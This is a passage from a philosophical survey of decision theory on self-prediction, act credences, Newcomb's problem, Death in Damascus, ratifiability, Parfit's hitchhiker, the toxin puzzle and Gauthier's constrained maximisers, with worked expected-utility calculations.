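James Joyce answered Levi in a 2002 paper that Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote at length. He agrees that nobody should reason "I will probably do this, so I should". But he thinks act credences help to explain how deliberation leads to action. An agent who regards an act as under her control is sure that she will do it if she decides to, and that she won't if she decides against it. If d is her credence that she will decide on A, then

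```
P(A) = 1 × d + 0 × (1 − d) = d
```

Anyone who has a credence about her own decision also has an act credence. Joyce thinks an agent needs a credence about her decision because deciding is partly coming to believe that she will perform the act. As option A begins to look better, she becomes more confident that she will choose it, and when she is certain, she has decided. Her belief about her own decision can make itself true, so forming it this way isn't wishful thinking, as it would be for a belief about the weather.

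Joyce's account makes act credences, your degrees of belief about what you will do, essential to choice only if you accept that becoming certain is part of deciding. Someone who thinks that a decision is an intention, and that the belief about what they will do follows from it, can agree with Levi that they had no such credence before they decided.

Hájek mentions other uses of act credences. They are central to Skyrms's model of deliberation and to a later one by Frank Arntzenius. In game theory, Robert Aumann's theory of correlated equilibrium assumes that all the players start with the same probabilities for every combination of acts, including their own. Levi accepts that his view conflicts with this assumption, and he thinks the conflict counts against the assumption. Rabinowicz thinks that most of game theory could do without act credences, because a player mainly needs to believe that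 the other players are rational, but he isn't sure that Aumann's results would still hold.

Act credences also seem useful in long deliberations. In one of Hájek's examples, you are choosing between jobs at two universities when one of them raises its offer by $10,000. You now seem more likely to accept that offer, even though you haven't decided. If you must also decide this week whether to renew your lease, the chance that you will move matters to that choice. Levi could say that while you think about the lease, the job is a future choice, so you may have credences about it. That is consistent, but your credence about the job would then disappear and return as your attention moved between the two questions.

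### Freedom and evidence about yourself

A different argument appeals to freedom. To someone who is choosing, her act is something to bring about rather than a fact to discover. The philosopher Huw Price argues that she therefore has no evidence about how she will choose. Jennie Louise discusses a related argument, that people who predict their own acts treat themselves as objects moved by outside causes and so deny that they are agents.

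Hájek replies that a deliberating agent usually has plenty of evidence about what she will choose. She remembers what she chose in similar situations, and she may notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. Our friends often predict what we will choose without denying that we choose it. Hájek also imagines that you study an unnamed person's options, tastes and habits, form a credence about what they will do, and then discover that the person is you. It would be strange if this discovery made your credence vanish.

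In *Deliberation and prediction*, Katia Vavova accepts much of this criticism but thinks Hájek overlooks what makes the thesis attractive. She uses Berislav Marušić's example of someone who is considering running a marathon but has kept only 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. It is hard to see how this person can sincerely resolve to run while believing that she will probably give up, but if she believes that she will succeed, she seems to be ignoring the evidence.

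Vavova compares her with a second runner, who is sure to train but has a 30 per cent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But the first runner can decide to keep training, whereas the second can't decide to win the lottery. If the first runner treats her own perseverance as a lottery, she is mistaken about what is up to her and may cause her own failure.

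Vavova concludes that deliberating about a choice complicates predicting it but doesn't rule it out. The runner should use her poor record as evidence that training will be difficult and plan accordingly, just as a smoker who wants to quit should arrange support. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also allows self-prediction in deliberation, but argues for limiting it because the standards that would guide someone fully rational and strong-willed still apply to some degree to people who expect to fall short of them.

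Vavova leaves open how the runner's credence should differ from the bookmaker's. She suggests that the runner might believe her chance of success is 30 per cent and yet be more than 30 per cent confident that she will succeed. Betting on that extra confidence could lose her money. If 100 people like her each paid 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if its holder runs, thirty would win, and together they would lose $20. Vavova also suggests that the runner could regard her record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds, and so be less sure that 30 per cent is the right figure. That seems more plausible, especially if her circumstances have changed since she broke her earlier resolutions.

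### Deciding and estimating

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, separate the two attitudes more sharply. In their example, a runner has an 80 per cent chance of getting a place and, judging by the evidence, an 80 per cent chance of running if she gets one. She can sensibly plan to run if she gets a place, but planning to run if she runs makes no sense. She can also make her plan depend on having a healthy ankle, because an injury would be a reason not to run, whereas merely wanting to stay in bed on the day would not.

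They explain this by contrasting predictions with decisions. Someone forecasting an election treats the result as independent of her forecast and tries to predict it correctly. But whether the runner runs depends on her concluding that she will. She settles the question by deciding, so she doesn't first need enough evidence that she will succeed.

Marušić and Schwenkler think ordinary decision theory misses this difference. Suppose the runner joins a training group because she calculates that it would give her an 80 per cent chance of running. She would then have to think "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20 per cent chance that I won't", which they consider incoherent. The thought sounds odd, but it may only combine a commitment with an estimate of how likely she is to keep it. For example, a runner can be fully committed and still prefer a hotel room that she can cancel.

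They do give evidence an important role. It can stop the runner from *knowing* that she will run, even if she decided for good reasons. They compare her to someone who has done a long calculation correctly but has good evidence that she often makes mistakes in such calculations. That person doesn't know that her answer is right.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) similarly distinguishes the view of your future that you get from a decision, which is based on your reasons for acting, from one based on what is likely. In its example, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts, and have told you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict the walk because you believe them, without having decided to take it. Ratoff (2024) defends the opposite view, that intentions are beliefs about what one will do and that practical reasoning is just predicting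 one's acts from the evidence. If deliberation is a kind of prediction, it can't exclude prediction. But Ratoff has to explain how someone can still decide when her evidence suggests she is equally likely to take one box or two.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi hardly disagree. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief, so for him an agent who is making up her mind is also predicting her act. Ramsey and Levi would call something a prediction only if it rested on ordinary evidence. But Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore earlier evidence about what she is likely to do, which is close to what Levi meant.

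On their view, what remains of the thesis comes from how people know their own minds, an idea they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you try to remember, but if they ask whether you believe it is raining now, you look out of the window. Philosophers call this *transparency* because you look through the question about your belief to the question about the weather. Similarly, you normally answer "What am I going to do now?" by considering what to do.

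In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) describe a guest whose landlady asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. While he is deciding, the second question only repeats the first. If she asked about tomorrow, he could answer with a prediction. A phone with a record of his usual orders could predict today's order while he was still thinking, but Liu and Price don't count the phone as part of the deliberating agent, because it has no responsibility for his choice.

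They also answer Hájek's complaint that, on the strong thesis, an agent's credences would vanish when she started to deliberate and reappear when she finished. A detective might be 75 per cent confident at breakfast that the butler is guilty, then find new evidence at lunch. While she is working out what it means, it would be misleading to report her credence as 75 per cent, but she has no new figure yet. Liu and Price think deliberation produces the same kind of harmless gap.

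The comparison shows that lacking a credence needn't be irrational, but not that the agent can always do without one. If the detective had to decide at once whether to lock the butler in his room, she would need some estimate of his guilt. An agent who has been predicted can be in a similar position. Her credence about the forecast may matter before she has finished deliberating, so for her the dispute is about more than words.

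### Which credences a predicted agent needs

EDT needs the participant's credence that the million is in the opaque box given each act. Textbooks usually define this by a ratio:

```
P(M given one box) = P(M and one box) / P(one box)
```

If she has no credence that she will take one box, the right-hand side is undefined, and EDT seems to have a problem. Rabinowicz thinks EDT can avoid it. Someone who knows that nine in ten one-boxers found the million can set her credence in the million given one box at 0.9, even if she has no idea how many people take one box or how likely she is to do so. Ramsey had already noted that one can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. Rabinowicz requires only that the agent could fill the gaps in her credences consistently. Hájek, who rejects the strong thesis, has also long argued against defining conditional probability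 by the ratio.

EDT can therefore work without act credences. But Jeffrey's original version assigned a probability to every act, so a follower of Jeffrey who accepted the strong thesis would have to weaken that part of the theory.

It also matters how we state the predictor's accuracy. Levi takes it to be the probability of a choice given the forecast. To apply EDT, one must convert this into the probability of a forecast given the choice, and he points out that the conversion brings in credences about the forecast and therefore about the act. He concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. To see how this happens, let x be the participant's credence that she will take one box and p her credence that the million is there. If the accuracy is 0.9 in both directions, then

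```
x = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)
p = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)
```

The only solution is x = p = 0.5, so she must assign even odds to her own choice. But Neal defines accuracy only as the probability of a correct forecast given the act. That gives only the second equation, so x can have any value or none. Levi's objection therefore doesn't apply to Neal's version of the problem.

The strong thesis causes more trouble for CDT, which uses p itself. The second equation can be rearranged as

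```
x = (p − 0.1) / 0.8
```

Each value of p fixes a value of x, so a participant who cannot have a credence about her act cannot have one about the contents of the box either. Hájek notes that the same is true of anything an agent thinks is correlated with her choice. For example, if you believe that your twin will choose as you do, you cannot have a credence about your twin's choice.

In Newcomb's problem this doesn't matter to CDT, because p cancels out. In the traveller's problem neither act dominates, so CDT needs a credence about where Death is to give an answer. Joyce remarks that act credences "wash out" of the calculation in both theories. This is true of the formulas, but in CDT an act credence can still affect the result by changing p.

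Levi accepts that his thesis counts against both CDT and Jeffrey's theory. He would keep a theory that uses only the probabilities of outcomes given each act, and he grants that it gives the same expected values as Jeffrey's. Under Neal's definition of accuracy, that theory recommends taking one box. Causal theorists therefore have more reason than evidential theorists to defend act credences.

### Why someone else can forecast the choice

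Even if these arguments are right, an outsider could still predict the choice. The predictor isn't deciding what the participant will do, so it can study the causes of the act as it would those of any other event. It also keeps the forecast secret, so the forecast doesn't affect the participant's reasoning.

The essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* shows how a prediction can fail when its subject learns it. A machine predicts people's acts with 99 per cent accuracy. One subject, Bob, refuses to do an act if he learns that the machine gives it a probability of 50 per cent or more, and does it if he learns that the probability is lower. The machine can predict Bob well as long as he doesn't see the result, and it might even be able to predict how he would react to any figure, but it can't show him a figure that turns out to be right.

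An obliging person might do an act if the machine shows her that it is at least 50 per cent likely, and otherwise not do it. A high figure and a low one would both turn out to be right, so accuracy alone doesn't settle which one the machine should show her. If Joyce is right about self-fulfilling beliefs, a deliberating agent is in much the same position with her own forecasts. If she became certain that she would take one box, or certain that she would take both, she would do what she believed. She can't choose between these beliefs by asking which would be true, so she has to consider which act is better.

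A predictor that knows how an agent reasons can work out what she will conclude. She could work it out too, but only by going through the same reasoning, and by then she would have decided. In Newcomb's problem, she can still look at herself as an outsider would and think that people like her usually take one box. This may be a good estimate, and it may affect how confident she is that the million is there, but it doesn't tell her which act is better. She also still has to deliberate, even though the predictor already has an answer, because that answer is a forecast of what she will do after deliberating.

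## Choices that look worse once you expect to make them

In Newcomb's problem, CDT ranks taking both boxes above taking one, however confident the participant is about what she will do. But when the traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, the ranking changes with her expectations. As she becomes more confident that she will be in one city, the other begins to look better. Philosophers call this difficulty *decision instability*.

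The example comes from a story in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man rides to Aleppo overnight and finds Death there, who knew all along that they would meet in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, and that a person dies only if the book correctly lists the city they will be in at the stated time.

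Suppose that Death's forecast is right with probability 0.9 whichever city the traveller chooses. Survival is worth 1,000 to her, death is worth 0, and travelling to Aleppo costs 80. Let p be her credence that she will go. Her credence that Death is in Aleppo is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p, and CDT values the acts at

```
U(Aleppo)   = 1000(0.9 − 0.8p) − 80
U(Damascus) = 1000(0.1 + 0.8p)
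```

| Credence p that she will go | CDT value of Aleppo | CDT value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 820 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 660 | 260 |
| 0.45 | 460 | 460 |
| 0.7 | 260 | 660 |
| 1 | 20 | 900 |

EDT avoids this problem because the values it assigns do not depend on p. Aleppo is worth 0.1 × 1000 − 80, or 20, and Damascus is worth 100. She has a 10 per cent chance of surviving in either city, so she may as well stay in Damascus and avoid the journey. To a causal theorist this looks like giving up, because once she has decided to stay, she is 90 per cent sure that Death is in Damascus, and by her own estimate leaving would be worth 820.

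An agent could try to avoid the instability by using only the credences she had before she began to deliberate. Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes someone who normally has a 0.01 per cent chance of leaving for Aleppo. From that figure, she would conclude that Death is in Damascus and flee. But by the time she has packed, she has strong evidence that he is in Aleppo, so her calculation is out of date. Schwarz says he knows of nobody who has defended this form of CDT, since it would let an agent choose an act while knowing that another is guaranteed to be better.

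### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for such choices. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best on the supposition that one has finally decided to do it. His slogan, as Sobel quotes it, was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." For an evidential theorist, the test compares

```
V(A given a decision to do A)  with  V(B given a decision to do A)
```

for every alternative B. It relies on the possibility of deciding on one act and then doing another, perhaps because of a slip.

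Jeffrey introduced the test to make EDT recommend two boxes. Suppose the predictor is 90 per cent accurate about decisions but can't foresee slips, where the participant decides on one option and takes the other. If she has decided on one box, her credence that the million is there is 0.9 whatever she then does, so one box is worth $900,000 and both are worth $901,000. Taking both is worth more, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided on both, one box is worth $100,000 and both are worth $101,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

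The argument fails if the predictor foresees slips too. Then a participant who decides on one box but slips and takes both should expect the opaque box to be empty, so one-boxing is ratifiable. Bas van Fraassen raised this kind of objection using two prisoners whose slips have a shared source. Because of it, Jeffrey had concluded by 1983 that ratifiability wasn't a complete solution.

Sobel finds van Fraassen's case somewhat implausible and prefers his own example of the cinema-goer and the subliminal popcorn signal. If she decides to stay in her seat but then finds herself going for popcorn anyway, the signal is the most likely explanation. That suggests there is popcorn, so going looks better. Staying is therefore not ratifiable, although it is sensible for someone nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. Going is ratifiable, because a firm decision to go would already have convinced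 her that there was popcorn.

Causal theorists can use the test with their own formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Weirich and William Harper count an option as ratifiable if it has the highest causal expected utility given that the agent takes it. Two-boxing is then the only ratifiable option in Newcomb's problem, but the traveller has no ratifiable option. Given that she goes, staying is better, 900 to 20, and given that she stays, going is better, 820 to 100. If travel were free, tossing a fair coin that Death couldn't predict would be ratifiable, provided she then thought him equally likely to be in either city. Many people have no such coin, so they can't use the test to choose.

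### Deliberating until credences settle

A causal theorist can instead apply Skyrms' law of motion to the table, so that p moves towards whichever act looks better. If p starts at 0.2, the traveller leans towards going, which makes going less attractive. If p starts at 0.7, she leans towards staying. In both cases p ends at 0.45 and she is still undecided.

Joyce argues in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012) that CDT requires this process. An agent should not make a binding choice until she has used all available information about what her acts would cause, and her own inclinations are part of that information. Arntzenius starts *No Regrets* (2007) from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. He thinks deliberation ends in a *mixed decision*, which gives each act a probability instead of selecting one.

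She still has to be somewhere at midnight, and Joyce and Arntzenius both accept that she may regret whichever act she ends up doing. Only Arntzenius counts that regret against the act's rationality. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should settle on an option. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that Arntzenius's proposal often depends on miscalculated expected utilities, and tentatively sides with Joyce.

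Joyce's view seems more workable, since a credence of 0.45 that she will go does not give the traveller a way to choose. If both acts are worth 460, she can simply pick one. But the figure of 460 should worry her, because travellers who deliberate in this way average much less. Suppose that 450 out of 1,000 such travellers go and 550 stay. If Death is right about 90 per cent of each group, only 100 survive, and the average payoff after the cost of the journeys is 64. Travellers who follow EDT and stay at home survive just as often but average 100, because none of them pays for a camel.

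The average could approach 460 only if Death couldn't foresee how a traveller's indecision would end. Suppose someone offers her, for a fee of 10, a fair coin that Death cannot predict. Tossing it would give her an even chance of survival wherever he is. That chance is worth 500, or 450 after subtracting the average travel cost of 40 and the fee. Under EDT, she should pay. Under CDT, she should refuse at equilibrium, because each city already has an expected value of 460 and the coin can only send her to one of them. Ahmed used an offer like this to argue against CDT in 2014, and Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, treat his case as a counterexample to Joyce's version of the theory.

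A causal theorist can correctly reply that one of the two cities is certainly better than the coin, but she has no idea which one, and people who turn the coin down usually die. The objection to her theory is powerful if Death can foresee how she will break the tie.

### When wanting to act is the bad news

Deciding to do something can give you evidence that it will turn out badly, even if nobody has predicted your choice. In 2007 Andy Egan described a man, Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would prefer a world without psychopaths, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he very strongly prefers living among them to dying. Egan's *murder lesion* case has the same structure: an assassin is about to shoot, but people who pull the trigger tend to have a brain lesion that ruins their aim.

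To put numbers on Paul's choice, suppose that killing the psychopaths and surviving is worth 10 to him, dying is worth −90, and leaving the button alone is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he doesn't. If x is his credence that he will press, then

```
P(psychopath) = 0.05 + 0.9x
U(press)      = 10 − 100 × P(psychopath) = 5 − 90x
V(press)      = 10 − 100 × 0.95          = −85
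```

Paul starts out nearly sure he won't press. With x at 0.01, CDT values pressing at about 4 and recommends it, while EDT recommends not pressing. Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational, and most people seem to agree.

Joyce replies that Egan has misapplied CDT by stopping the calculation too early. Paul's growing inclination to press gives him evidence about whether he is a psychopath, and CDT stops favouring pressing once x reaches 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019), Armendt offers what he calls the Simple Response, which needs no additions to CDT. CDT assesses acts by the agent's current credences, so it favours pressing only while Paul thinks he is probably not a psychopath. If his inclination to press changes that belief, CDT favours not pressing.

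This answers the charge that CDT ignores evidence, but not all of Egan's complaint. When deliberation settles, the two acts are equally good according to CDT, so on Joyce's account Paul may press, whereas Egan judged that he may not. If the stated credences are right, 95 per cent of people who press after this deliberation die, just as most undecided travellers do.

Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, accepts Egan's cases as counterexamples to CDT and proposes a new theory designed to stay close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Gallow and David Barnett with another approach. They suggest measuring how far each act falls short of being ratifiable. With two options, an act's degree of ratifiability is its causal value minus the other act's, with both values calculated on the assumption that the agent does the first act. On their proposal, the agent should choose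 the act with the higher degree.

| Problem | Act | Its value if done | Value of the alternative | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, accuracy 0.9 | One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| | Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | +$1,000 |
| Damascus | Go | 20 | 900 | −880 |
| | Stay | 100 | 820 | −720 |
| Button | Press | −85 | 0 | −85 |
| | Don't press | 0 | 5 | −5 |

This rule recommends taking both boxes, staying in Damascus and not pressing the button, as many two-boxers would like a theory to do. Jack Spencer objects that it sometimes forbids an option that the agent will in fact take, even though, given what taking it indicates, that option has better prospects than all the others.

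In *Egan and Agents*, Dohrn reaches the same verdicts on Newcomb's problem and the button by revising EDT. The method is to pick a feature that matters to the outcome and is correlated with the act but causally independent of it, then check EDT's advice with the feature present and with it absent. In Newcomb's problem, the feature is whether the million is in the box. EDT's preference for one box costs the participant $1,000 either way, so she knows in advance that EDT will mislead her. Dohrn tells her to calculate with "fictive" credences that make the million equally likely given either act, which favours taking both boxes. In Paul's case, EDT's advice is wrong if he isn't a psychopath and saves his life if he is. He has no proof that it will mislead him, so he can use his real credences.

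The test works for these two cases, but it looks very much like dominance reasoning in another form. With the forecast held fixed, a one-boxer gets $1,000 less than she would have by taking both boxes. She will deny that this shows she was misled, because the two sides disagree about whether to hold the forecast fixed.

### Choosing at random

The traveller's coin raises the question of what a predictor can know about someone who chooses at random. In 1969 Nozick excluded such choices from Newcomb's problem by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds this as arbitrary as penalising participants for using logarithms. He also doubts a ban could be complete, since people can randomise in their heads. Someone could, for instance, take one box if the sum of the digits in her phone number is even, and she is unlikely to know whether it is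 until she adds them up.

Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart but can't foresee each random choice is right 80 per cent of the time, as it was with groups A and B.

A participant who has settled on 0.8 is like someone who knows she belongs to group A. She can deduce that the million is there, so her final act is no longer evidence about what the box contains. If her random device selects one box, then under both EDT and CDT she should ignore it and take both boxes.

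Her choice of a probability is still strong evidence of what is in the box. People who stick to 0.8 average $1,000,200, and people who stick to 0.2 average $800. She can get the larger sum only if she is someone who follows the device, because a predictor that foresaw her overriding it would leave the box empty. In Scott Aaronson's version of the problem, mixing has no advantage. If the predictor expects her to take one box with probability p, it puts in the million with probability p. EDT then recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, as in the original problem, although the predictor may be right only half the time about people who randomise.

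Neal finds a case in which both theories favour a little randomness. The predictor runs three imperfect simulations of the participant and goes by the majority. If she and her copies each take one box with probability p, the chance that at least two copies take one box, and her average payoff, are

```
q      = 3p²(1 − p) + p³
payoff = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p)
```

Her average payoff peaks at $1,000,000.08, when p is about 0.99983. Taking both boxes once in 6,000 times gains her about 17 cents on average and costs her only about 8 cents, because a single copy that takes both boxes can't change the majority.

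She would reach the same figure from the inside, not knowing whether she is the real participant or one of the three copies. If she is real, which has a probability of 1/4, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is a copy, it gains $1 million, but only when the other two copies disagree. These considerations balance when

```
(1/4) × $1,000 = (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000
```

which gives the same p. If she considered a slightly higher probability, two boxes would look better, and if she considered a lower one, one box would, so the mixture is stable. Eight cents is a trivial gain, but Neal uses it to make a point about copies. A participant and her simulations can share a policy and still act differently, so she shouldn't assume that whatever she does, they all do.

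### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed devised a two-stage problem in which CDT seems to recommend a sure loss. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast that the participant would take one box, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before anyone opens the opaque box, the participant must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Both bets are fair if the predictor's accuracy is 0.75.

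| Plan | Total if the forecast was one box | Total if the forecast was two |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the forecast is 80% accurate. When the time comes to bet, both theories recommend betting that the forecast was right, which is worth $5 on average. A follower of CDT who foresees this will take either one box or both, and then bet that the forecast was right. But whatever the forecast was, each of these plans pays $50 less than making the opposite choice of boxes and betting that the forecast was wrong. So she could certainly have done better, which is the objection two-boxers make to taking one box in the original problem. Ahmed accepts that EDT is open to the same objection, since it recommends taking one box and betting that the forecast was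 right, but he aims to show that the objection is no reason to prefer CDT.

Schwarz's post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes two principles. The first says that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. The second applies the same rule to sequences of acts, and Ahmed argues that whatever supports the first principle also supports the second. The usual causal reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that an agent can't carry out a whole sequence at will, so we should judge each choice when she makes it. This reply is consistent, but it means she must accept a $50 loss that she could foresee.

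Neal answers that nobody could set up the problem without fantastic technology. If the participant uses CDT to choose a whole plan, she discards both "bet right" plans because other plans dominate them. Taking one box and betting wrong is worth $75 for certain, and taking both and betting wrong is worth 200p − 25, where p is now her credence that the forecast was one box. Like the traveller, she then finds that leaning towards either option makes the other look better. If she leans towards one box, p rises above 0.5 and two boxes look better, and if she leans towards two, p falls below 0.5 and one box looks better.

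To show how her deliberation could end, Neal imagines a display showing "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, and her choice is whatever the display shows when the time runs out. She presses the button whenever the other number looks better, so the display shows each number about half the time. As she can't tell exactly when the time will run out, her choice is in effect random. It would depend on details such as when she fidgeted or thought about dinner, which no predictor that sorts people into categories could foresee. She would then have no reason to believe that the forecast was 80 per cent likely to match her choice. If p is 0.5 and her choice is independent of the forecast, the chance of a match is exactly 0.5, which makes it a bad bet that the forecast was right.

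This argument is good for participants who choose whole plans, but it works less well against Ahmed's own target, the participant who expects to bet right and chooses her boxes accordingly. For her, one box is worth 200p − 75 and two boxes are worth $25, so one box is better if p is above 0.5. Leaning towards one box raises p, and leaning towards two lowers it. Her first inclination therefore reinforces itself, and a predictor that detected it could often be right. Neal suspects that someone who noticed how much depended on a first impression would keep deliberating, but he doesn't pursue the point.

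If the predictor simulates her thinking almost perfectly, she may be the simulation, and she should expect her other self to adopt the same plan. Taking one box and betting right is then worth nearly $125, and it is the only plan that still looks best once she expects to follow it. It is the right choice under both CDT and EDT. Neal doubts that a simulation could be accurate enough, because such unstable deliberation would magnify the slightest error.

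He asks whether his argument also covers the *adversarial offer* that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described in 2021. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has predicted what she will do and has put $3 in each box he expects her not to buy. He can't have expected her to buy both, so at least one box has at least a 50 per cent chance of holding $3. Under CDT, the expected profit from buying that box is at least 50 cents. Yet if the seller is right about 90 per cent of purchases, the buyer loses an average of 70 cents on each one. If she really does settle her indecision at random, the seller is right only half the time and she makes the expected 50 cents on average. But people don't always break ties at random, and a buyer who takes the left-hand box whenever she can't decide would lose money to any seller who had noticed the habit.

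## Good dispositions and rational acts

The buyer who always breaks ties to the left would be better off with a different habit, and she can know this before she meets the seller. But a habit that is good to have can lead to acts that cost her money and gain her nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational habit makes such acts rational. Two stories have shaped most of this debate. In both, the agent benefits from a disposition before she has to act on it.

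### Paying the driver and drinking the toxin

The first story, *Parfit's hitchhiker*, comes from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A traveller's car breaks down at night in a desert, and the only other driver for miles stops. He cares only about himself, so he will take her home only if he expects a reward. She has no money with her, but she can promise to pay him, say, $100 when they arrive. No court would enforce the promise, and they will never meet again. She cannot lie convincingly, so the driver can tell whether she will pay.

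Once she is home, paying would cost her $100 and bring her nothing. If she always chooses what will be best for her from then on, she won't pay. She can work this out in the desert, so she can't promise sincerely, and the driver leaves her there.

Suppose she values her life at $1 million, and the driver judges correctly with probability R whether or not she would pay. Before he makes up his mind, her prospects are

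```
if she would pay:      R × ($1,000,000 − $100)
if she would not pay:  (1 − R) × $1,000,000
```

Being someone who would pay is better whenever R is above 0.500025. With R at 0.9, it is worth about $900,000, compared with $100,000 for being someone who wouldn't. The driver predicts the traveller's choice, but unlike a participant in Newcomb's problem, she knows the prediction by the time she acts. She has already been rescued, so refusing to pay can't be evidence that she won't be, and EDT, like CDT, recommends keeping the $100.

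The second story is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Spohn used to argue for one-boxing. In Kavka's original version, quoted in *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010), an eccentric billionaire will pay you $1 million if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day. The money reaches your bank account hours before you are due to drink the toxin. Kavka excludes tricks such as hypnosis, or a side bet that would make drinking worthwhile.

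| | Drink | Don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink at midnight | $1 million and a day's illness | $1 million |
| Don't intend to drink | A day's illness | Nothing |

Not drinking is better in both rows, and the best result comes from intending to drink and then not drinking. But you can't plan for that result, because someone who plans not to drink doesn't intend to drink. Kavka concluded that we can't adopt an intention merely because having it would benefit us, since intentions depend on our reasons for the act. *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner, 2024) uses a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but the result is an irrational one. Wapner treats this failure as a clue to the nature of intention.

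Many people who would pay the driver would pour the toxin away. Gratitude and fairness probably explain some of the difference, since the driver wants his $100 and the billionaire doesn't care whether anyone drinks. If we leave those feelings out, as the stories require, the two cases are very similar. In each, someone examines the agent, the agent benefits from what they find, and the act comes later, when it can only leave her worse off.

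### Binding oneself before the forecast

CDT recommends acquiring a profitable disposition if doing so can still influence the prediction. Suppose a participant in Newcomb's problem can take a pill that would make her a committed one-boxer before the predictor examines her. If the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, one-boxers average $799,000 more than two-boxers, so a follower of CDT should be willing to pay up to that much for the pill. Once the contents of the boxes are fixed, the pill would only make her leave $1,000 behind, so she should refuse it even if it is free.

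She could also bind herself by changing the payoffs. Before the examination, she could give a friend $2,000 and ask him to return it only if she takes one box. Taking both boxes would then gain her $1,000 and lose her $2,000, so CDT would recommend taking one box even at the moment of choice. If the traveller could sign an enforceable contract in the desert, she too would have an ordinary reason to pay.

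The hard cases are those where the agent has changed only her dispositions. After taking the pill, a participant still has two options and the same payoffs as everyone else. Causal theorists can say that taking the pill was rational but the one-boxing it leads to is not.

Binding yourself also requires foresight, and in the classic problem participants usually hear of the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. CDT's advice about self-training depends, oddly, on when the predictor examines the agent. Someone who starts training herself on Tuesday can influence only forecasts based on what she is like from Tuesday onwards. If one predictor examined her on Monday and another will do so on Wednesday, CDT advises her to become a person who takes both of the first predictor's boxes and only one of the second's, even if the two offers are otherwise identical.

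### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier thought that acting on the right disposition could itself be rational. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983) distinguishes *parametric* choices, where the chooser's environment is fixed, from *strategic* ones, where it responds to her as a chooser. Suppose Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian isn't there. Her choice is parametric if Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, and strategic if Brian will go only if he expects her to be there. Gauthier argues that always maximising one's own good works for parametric choices, but that in strategic ones people who do this get less of what they want than some people who hold back from maximising.

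His main example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives one person's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, where u″ is greater than u′.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | u″ | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | u′ |

Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Yet two defectors get only u′ each, while two cooperators get u″.

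A *straightforward maximiser* always picks the act with the best expected result, so she defects. A *constrained maximiser* considers how likely the other person is to cooperate, and cooperates if she expects to do better that way than if everyone defected. Otherwise she defects, so people she recognises as uncooperative can't take advantage of her. According to McClennen's summary in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009), Gauthier concludes that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility.

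Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) sets out Gauthier's argument for the case where everyone can see each other's dispositions. Let r be the probability that the other person is a constrained maximiser, u′ the payoff without cooperation, and u″ the higher payoff when both cooperate. A straightforward maximiser can expect only u′, because nobody will cooperate with her. A constrained maximiser can expect ru″ + (1 − r)u′, which is higher unless r is 0.

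Nobody is that easy to read, so in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement* Gauthier assumes only that people are *translucent*. As Koons (1994) explains in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, this means that each person has a reasonably good chance of identifying how another makes decisions. Other people are then more likely to take you for a constrained maximiser if you really are one, and this gives you more opportunities to cooperate. Gauthier uses three probabilities:

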